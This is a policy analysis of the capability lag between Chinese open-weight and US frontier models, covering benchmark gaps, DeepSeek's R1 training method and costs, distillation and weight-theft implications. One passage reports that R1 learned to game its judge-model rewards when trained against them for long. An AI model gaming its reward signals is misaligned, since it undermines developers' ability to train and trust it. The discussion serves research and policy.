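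Results on WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code, also suggest that open models are further behind than Epoch's index indicates. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, written in mid-2025, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. They still hadn't caught up with the o1 generation eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. On Epoch's index, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had overtaken o1-preview after four months, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken the full o1 by July 2025. A state that relied on the index would have thought it had an equal model, but that model would have been weaker on unfamiliar technical problems. WeirdML is only one benchmark with 19 tasks, though, and its creators call their conclusions tentative.

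There are good reasons to doubt that the private gap is as large as eight to ten months. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through third-party hosting companies rather than send the questions to Chinese developers. Software faults at the host can make a model perform worse and are hard to detect, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests in particular. But hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented itself, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

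Some of these "private" benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have to send their questions to the companies whose models they test. Either could have raised the closed models' scores and made the lag look longer. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. Finally, the private tests cover different skills from the public ones. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning were private, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject.

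These objections cast more doubt on the estimate of a near-doubling than on the claim that public tests make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. The effect was large for V4 Pro, which measured two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's.

### The gap that the timing argument needs

When Moonshot released K3, the model scored about 5.2 ECI points below Fable 5, then the highest scorer. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so the backward-looking gap, which is based on the leader's past speed, was 4.4 months. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to reach Fable 5's score, and it depends on how fast they improve. They will need 4.4 months if they also gain 14 points a year, more than six months if they gain 10, and about three if they gain 20.

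The two gaps diverge when the leader makes a large jump. If an American company released a model 20 points above everything else tomorrow, the backward-looking gap wouldn't change that day, because the follower would still be level with the same older model. But the follower would have much further to go to catch up. A state would most want to steal the weights of a model like this, and the published lag wouldn't show how long it would have to wait for a comparable one without theft.

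scaling01 tried to forecast the forward-looking gap (R in the timing formula) for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. By extending past trends, the post put Moonshot 8.6 months behind it and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, 8.8 months behind. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14.

Those forecasts are sensitive to uncertain scores. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own index. The post also used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which Epoch later raised to 157.3. At Moonshot's pace of improvement, that revision alone would shorten Moonshot's forecast by about a month and a half, to roughly seven months.

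The past offers a firmer guide, since for older models the wait is over. Using the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, it is possible to count the time from each record-setting American release to the first Chinese model with a higher central estimate:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
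| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

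The average lag is 6.5 months. If theft would otherwise succeed in month 1, a defence that holds for a year delays the rival's access to comparable capability by about five and a half months for the average model and more than eight for one like o3.

The average is probably somewhat low as an estimate of R. It leaves out three record-setting models that no Chinese developer had matched by September 1, including GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been out for almost six months. The scores also rely heavily on public benchmarks, and the count starts at a model's release rather than its completion. On the other hand, small scoring errors can move individual dates a lot. Kimi K2 Thinking came within one point of o3 in November 2025, and counting that as a match would shorten the wait from 9.4 months to 6.7.

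### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops. DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier trend fell from 11.9 months in December 2024 to 1.8 months in January 2025, when it released R1. Measuring just after a strong Chinese release therefore makes China look as if it has almost caught up, while measuring just before one makes it look as if it is falling behind.

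By Epoch AI's central estimates, the best Chinese model was about 8.5 months behind on January 1, 2026, and 7 months behind on July 15. The release of K3 immediately cut the lag to 4.4 months, but it had grown to almost 6 by September 1. In points, the gap was 8.6 at the start of the year, rose to nearly 11 in late April after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, and fell to about 5 after K3.

The gap narrowed over the first eight months of the year, but most of the change came from a single model. The lag on cyber skills alone had also narrowed somewhat before K3, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months, according to UK AI Security Institute figures cited in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, which did not include K3, the gap in general capability had instead grown since R1. In September, open models were still about seven months behind on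 a test of reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, though Epoch's scores stop just before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly six to eight months, varying by two or three months in either direction, better than it fits steady convergence.

These scores don't show how the follower caught up, which is what premise 2 is about. scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress and found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some point between August and October 2025. But scaling01 acknowledged that this might only mean that following is easier than leading, that the index measures skills that are easy to train for, or that the two Chinese companies that improved fastest had been lucky.

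## What developers' technical reports show: reasoning training copied in months, pretraining scale less easily

Benchmark scores show when a follower caught up, but the best public evidence of how comes from developers' reports on their own training. DeepSeek's papers are unusually detailed. By their account, DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning training in about four months, using a few hundred thousand dollars of computing. The cost was this low only because DeepSeek already had a large pretrained model, which had taken almost twenty times as much computing to produce.

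### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture of experts, a model with many small sub-networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

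Such a model can sometimes solve a hard mathematics problem, but not reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve on this, producing a model called R1-Zero. During training, the model attempted problems with checkable answers, and a program compared its final number with the known solution or ran its code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of good reasoning, and avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

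To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used a method that its own researchers had invented, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. Answer *i* earns a reward rᵢ, and GRPO compares this reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average. The training program then adjusts the weights to increase

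J = average over *i* of [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

Here ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing answer *i*, divided by the model's probability of writing it before the update. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a few lucky answers can't change the model too much at once. Dᵢ penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dᵢ equals x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability of writing the answer divided by the updated model's, and it is zero when the two models agree.

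DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If four are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An update that makes a right answer 20 percent more likely raises its term in J from 1.73 to 2.08, and one that makes a wrong answer 10 percent less likely raises its term from −0.58 to −0.52. The program therefore shifts the model towards whatever reasoning produced the right answers.

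If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. At the start of training, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. If all problems were equally hard, about 93 percent of its groups of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer, compared with fewer than 2 percent for a model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts.

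GRPO also needs less compute than the usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. But GRPO isn't essential, since PPO came close to it in DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, once researchers had tuned PPO carefully.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent in 10,400 training updates. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it how. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the same results in the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They conclude that pretrained models have considerable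 potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To make the model people could use, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four steps:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which V3 and human annotators then rewrote and checked.
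2. It ran reinforcement learning again, adding a reward for sticking to one language.
3. It generated many answers with the resulting model and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by other models.

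DeepSeek used the judge models for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates in step 4, because training with them for longer led the model to game them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that rewards from judge models work only once the model's reasoning is solid.

These steps added little to R1-Zero's mathematical ability. The AIME score fell to 59 percent after step 1 and finished at 79.8 percent, two points above R1-Zero's. The steps improved everyday usefulness more, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, from 24.7 to 87.6.

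### Why reasoning training spread so fast

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model by December 2024, when it described in its V3 report how it had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

Other groups were also working on reasoning training. DeepSeek compared its models with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team had released in 2024. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) also cites Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and DAPO, an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning. Of these, the Qwen model is the strongest evidence of independent development because it came out before R1, so its developers could not have learned the method from DeepSeek's paper.

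Reasoning training was copied quickly partly because it takes relatively little compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 512 H800 chips a little over eight days. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a model with 30 billion weights, so it could test the idea with less compute. The questions for R1's training included 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 from programming contests. Problems like these already exist with known answers, so nobody has to write out the reasoning.

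It also helped followers to know that the approach could work. OpenAI had to find that out, and presumably spent time on ideas that failed. It hid o1's full reasoning from users, but it couldn't hide that training a model to reason at length greatly improved its scores.

R1's match with o1 was uneven, as DeepSeek's own comparison shows:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
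| AIME 2025 (held after R1's training) | 75% | 80% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The two models were closest in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They were furthest apart on obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took many of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

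Some commentators thought the excitement about R1 was misplaced. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls R1 a good but ordinary model, substantially behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, R1 beat o1-preview but not the full o1. DeepSeek had therefore reproduced the training method before it could match OpenAI's best results with it.

### What the $6 million covered

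The best-known number from these papers is V3's training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It later costed R1 in the same way:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
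| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The work on R1-Zero and R1 came to $294,000, or 5 percent of the total. Almost everything else went into pretraining.

The pretraining figure is plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for every weight the token uses. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing that in 2.66 million chip-hours would require each chip to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run.

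V3 took less computing to train than other models largely because it uses fewer weights for each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3 with the 30.8 million Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a model that was no better. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, eleven times as many as V3. Since Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, this alone accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

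But the total leaves out most of what a company needs before it can train V3. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and the R1 figure excludes the trials on the 30-billion-weight model. V3's post-training looks especially cheap because it used reasoning from an R1-series model whose own training cost appears elsewhere.

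These omissions are probably large. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs made up a quarter of DeepSeek's spending, for example, V3 would have required more than $22 million in computing. Even that would be cheap for a state. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the bans on shipping advanced chips to China, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

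Because DeepSeek published its models' weights, outsiders can confirm the models' size and test what they can do, but they can't count the company's failed runs or see everything in its training data. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train V3-Base on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages it collected contained many such outputs. Peer review doesn't settle such questions, because referees can ask for more detail but can't repeat a training run of this size.

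Published reports also make replication look easier than it is, since companies mostly write about projects that worked. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers don't show how many other companies tried the same thing and failed. Developers also choose their own comparisons, though this doesn't always make them overconfident. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated about eight months from a wider set of tests.

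### What pretraining takes besides a recipe

Reasoning training may be cheap, but it starts from pretrained models that are expensive, and American developers appear to spend far more on theirs. Epoch AI estimates models' total training compute, whereas the figures below for V3 and V4-Pro come from the rule of thumb and cover only pretraining.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of R1 |
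|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 125 |

Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 speculative, but even if they were off by a factor of three, both models would still be far above the Chinese ones.

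DeepSeek has also been scaling up more slowly than the frontier. Its pretraining compute roughly tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or more than eightfold over 16 months. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro. At the frontier's rate of growth, a 50-fold increase takes almost two and a half years.

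Chinese developers are usually six to eight months behind. The gap would be years if capability depended on compute alone, so better methods must be making up much of the difference. For example, DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash, the smaller model in its V4 series, with about a quarter less compute than V3, by the same rule of thumb. Yet V4-Flash's base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek credits improvements in architecture, data and training. A larger training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, but the model never led Epoch's index.

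Better methods have not replaced scale equally well for every ability. DeepSeek tested the base models of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro before any post-training:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigBench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
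| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |

V4-Pro was at most slightly better than the others at reasoning, but it could recall almost twice as many facts. After post-training, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when DeepSeek let it reason for longer. It still recalled fewer facts, and it did worse on the hardest agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. A model with web search can look up some of the missing facts, so the gap in recall matters less when search is available.

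Large-scale pretraining also brings engineering problems that don't show up in smaller runs. DeepSeek trained V3 without ever going back to an earlier saved version. Training V4 was much less stable, with sudden spikes in the model's error. Restarting from an earlier save stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert sub-networks, and the router seemed to make those values worse.

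DeepSeek found two remedies. When a spike occurred, the training program went back a short way and temporarily used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose which experts each token went to, which broke the feedback between the router and the experts. DeepSeek also capped some of the numbers inside the experts, keeping one set between −10 and 10. It says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

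DeepSeek published both, so the next developer can avoid a problem that DeepSeek had to solve by experiment. This kind of knowledge spreads much as the recipe for reasoning does. But a developer still needs thousands of chips that can work together for weeks, trillions of tokens of good text, and staff who can keep such a training run going.

Developers outside China and the United States can meet these demands at V3's scale. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean developers of A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights, planned its pretraining around 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days. A.X K2 has the same number of layers and experts as V3, and a government programme for national AI models backed the project. The report appeared 20 months after DeepSeek's, even though V3's design was public, but the Korean team may not have started right away.

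DeepSeek turned V3-Base into a competitive reasoning model for about $300,000, so a state that stole a pretrained model could probably do the same. It would skip pretraining, the stage that is hardest to reproduce, and it wouldn't need to wait for the developer to finish post-training. Security that protects only finished models would therefore leave much of the value unprotected.

### Kimi K3 and the rising cost of post-training

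The contrast between easily copied reasoning training and hard-to-copy pretraining scale fits 2025 better than 2026. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, four times as many as V3 and 1.75 times as many as V4-Pro, released less than three months earlier. scaling01 points out that K3 is the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion weights.

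Moonshot had tested K3's basic design on a much smaller model, Kimi-Linear. In a standard language model, each token can refer back to every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examines K3's published configuration and finds that 69 of its 93 layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 can still look back at the whole text, using a version of a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek's earlier models. Kimi-Linear, which has 48 billion weights, combined the two kinds of layer in almost the same proportions, and K3 is 58 times as large.

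K3 can handle a million tokens at once, as V4-Pro can, but it isn't cheap to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's prices as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and notes that Moonshot's model, unlike R1, was not sold as a discount alternative to American models.

K3's training compute depends on how many weights each token uses and on the amount of training text, so we can't calculate it from the total number of weights alone. If K3 used the same share of its weights as V4-Pro and trained on as much text, its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. K3 scored 7 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, eleven months after GPT-5's release. The true compute figure could be lower because K3 is extremely sparse, meaning each token uses only a small share of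 the weights.

K3 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can build and train a very large model, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies can match American spending on compute. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On the assumptions above, K3 used about a sixth of that amount 17 months later. Epoch AI's trend implies that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

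Post-training is becoming more expensive. R1's reinforcement learning cost 5 percent as much as V3's pretraining, so it could expand about twentyfold before the two cost the same. American developers were already expanding reinforcement learning quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

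DeepSeek's methods have also become more elaborate. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It also trained separate versions for different amounts of reasoning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, a form of distillation that used only DeepSeek's own models as teachers. For tasks without a checkable answer, it trained the model both to produce answers and to judge them against written criteria.

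Reinforcement-learning tasks now take longer. When DeepSeek trained R1, it used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1-Zero's answers could run to 65,536 tokens in the last part of training, so each update, based on 512 answers, involved at most about 34 million tokens. For V4, DeepSeek built a reinforcement-learning system that can handle a million tokens per attempt. With the same number of answers per update, the maximum would be more than 500 million tokens.

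Catch-up times for later reasoning models are mixed evidence on whether rising costs have slowed followers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking slightly outscored OpenAI's o4-mini on Epoch AI's scores in July 2025, a little over three months after o4-mini's release. That is slightly faster than the four months DeepSeek took to overtake o1-mini. But Chinese developers took more than nine months to overtake o3, a stronger model that OpenAI released in the same month as o4-mini. They may have lacked the computing power to apply reasoning training on the same scale, or OpenAI may have made further advances in o3 that it didn't publish.

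If reinforcement learning comes to cost as much as pretraining, knowing how to do it will no longer be enough to catch up in four months. A rival would need enough chips for both stages, while someone who stole the finished weights would get the results of both at once.

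## How many Chinese developers are close to the frontier, and what their number proves

DeepSeek and Moonshot, which get most of the attention, have many domestic competitors. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including start-ups, non-profit laboratories and some of the country's largest technology companies.

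This number supports an argument against trying to delay theft. One company might catch up through luck or a single leak, but when several catch up within months of each other, China seems to have a general ability to replicate frontier models. Guarding one American laboratory's weights can't stop that. The argument depends on these companies being close to the frontier and having got there separately.

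### The field in late 2026

No single ranking covers every developer's newest model, so the table below draws on three. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* compares open-weight models on the company's own index. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese test of general ability. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports Arena's ratings for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Scores are comparable only within a ranking, so the table also gives each ranking's top score.

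| Developer | Origin | Model | Weights | Score | Best score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 46 | 65 | Artificial Analysis |
| Tencent | Large technology company | Hy4 | Open | 35 | 65 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek | Start-up | V4.1 Flash | Open | 33 | 65 | Artificial Analysis |
| Z.ai | Start-up, formerly Zhipu AI | GLM-5.3 | Open | 32 | 65 | Artificial Analysis |
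| Xiaomi | Smartphone maker | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 30 | 65 | Artificial Analysis |
| MiniMax | Start-up, now listed in Hong Kong | M3.1 Flash | Open | About 42 | 74 | SuperCLUE |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | Not stated | 42 | 74 | SuperCLUE |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud company | Qwen4-Max | Closed | 1751 | 1824 | Arena |
| Baidu | Search company | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | Not stated | 1668 | 1838 | Arena |

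The 65 belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 11 points ahead of the next Chinese model in the table. That lead is nearly as large as the gap between Kimi and the American leader in October. The other four Chinese models are within five points of one another, and all score below 36, the October score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

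Other rankings put different companies near the top. DeepSeek came within three points of Moonshot on SuperCLUE. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max beat K3.1 Pro by 68 points in Arena's front-end coding ratings, which IT之家 published on November 23. But Qwen4-Max led on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's own announcement, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

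More Chinese developers looked close to the frontier before Artificial Analysis changed its tests. In one week of April 2026, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek released models that scored 54, 54 and 52 on its index, against 60 for the best American model (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60 percent of it uses private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12.

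Some of that increase is probably because trailing models do worse on private tests, but the new version also dropped questions that had become too easy, so the lag in months may not have quadrupled. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the usual lag for Chinese models.

Four Chinese companies have each led the catch-up at some point. By September 2026, Chinese models had overtaken ten American models that had held the record on Epoch's index. Moonshot was the first Chinese company to pass four of those models, Alibaba was the first to pass three, Z.ai two and DeepSeek one. Tencent and Xiaomi now score about as well as two of these four companies.

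### Whether four successes are four pieces of evidence

Four successes are strong evidence of a general ability only if the companies succeeded separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four companies has a one-in-five chance of catching up by luck. If they work in isolation, the chance that all four do so is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Now suppose that any company that succeeds publishes its model, and that each of the others then has a four-in-five chance of copying it. The chance that all four end up with a comparable model is

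0.84⁴ − 0.64⁴ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. (Each company now has an 84 percent chance of either getting lucky or being able to copy, and the subtraction removes the cases in which nobody got lucky and there was nothing to copy.) An observer who counted four successes would be wrong to treat luck as a 1-in-625 explanation.

Chinese developers do learn from one another. Many built their early models on Meta's open-weight Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. They later moved to mixture-of-experts designs, of which DeepSeek had published an especially effective version, and Kimi K3 includes a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek's earlier models. The companies also recruit from overlapping groups of researchers, some of whom have worked at American laboratories. Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent's chief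 AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work for OpenAI.

The Chinese developers may also depend on the same American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the three campaigns sought different capabilities but seemed to use similar methods. CNAS thinks this may indicate coordination, though companies facing the same defences might also arrive at the same methods independently.

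CNAS argues that American capabilities spread even to companies that never query an American model. Once one Chinese developer trains on Claude's answers and publishes the resulting model, its competitors can distill from that model instead, which is much easier because nobody can ban their accounts or hide the model's reasoning. If American companies blocked all but one distillation campaign, the rest of China's industry could still benefit from that one.

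It is hard to know how much of the catch-up distillation explains. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. They also can't infer the answer from benchmark scores. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because engineering skills are easier to distill or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

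The timing of releases is better evidence that the companies have abilities of their own. Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek could not have copied one another's April models, because they released them in the same week and training takes months. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, reports that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba arrived within days of each other in July. These companies could still have drawn on the same earlier releases or on outputs from the same American models. But each must have had a team able to turn such material into a model near the frontier at about the same time.

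Open-weight developers outside China offer a rough comparison, since they can download the same models and read the same papers. On the Artificial Analysis index, Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, scores 31, level with the Chinese models behind Moonshot's. The French company Mistral's Large 4 scores 26, while Beam 1.0 from Reflection scores 18 and Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 14. Published work evidently doesn't bring everyone to the same level, so the Chinese companies' staff, data and computing must account for some of their success. (These developers may have had less time or different aims, so the comparison can't show how much.)

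The number of Chinese developers is therefore good evidence for premise 1, that rivals match frontier models within months, but weak evidence for premise 2, that they do it without help the leader could cut off. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, the replication lag would probably grow by a few months at most, because many other teams in China can make good use of what is available to them. But we can't tell from their number how those teams would do if the supply of American model outputs, published models and advanced chips shrank for all of them at once.

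The same distinction matters for the replication lag, because a state needs only its quickest developer to catch up. If each developer's lag were equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16 months, one developer would take 10 months on average, but the quickest of four independent developers would average 6.4. If the same shortages held back all four equally, the quickest would still take 10 months on average.

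Late 2026 provides an early but messy test of whether Chinese developers relied on the same inputs, since a slowdown across all of them would be a sign that they did. The United States tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to computing power. American developers also strengthened their defences against distillation, and this has reportedly become a problem for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But American companies also released much stronger models that autumn, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its index, so a wider gap in scores isn't enough to show that Chinese developers slowed down.

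After Moonshot released K3, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, discussed this dependence with the council's president, Michael Froman, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman 2026). McGuire says that China is keeping its lag to six to eight months only by becoming more reliant on American technology. He cites White House claims that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American laboratories to train K3. If he is right, the number of Chinese competitors is weak evidence of how long replication would take without that technology.

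### How one theft could reach many developers

Open publication also increases the damage that a single theft could do. A company that received stolen weights could use the model to generate training data, train its own model on that data, and publish the result. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the American developer couldn't limit the number of queries, hide the model's reasoning, or protect its best model by not releasing it.

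Suppose a Chinese company gets a stolen model in month 1 and publishes a model trained on the stolen model's answers in month 5. If independent replication would have taken until month 7, every other Chinese developer can start learning from the published model two months earlier. A country without any serious AI developer also gains, because it can download that model instead of waiting for an independent one. The copy might be weaker than the original, but improving on it would be easier than starting from nothing.

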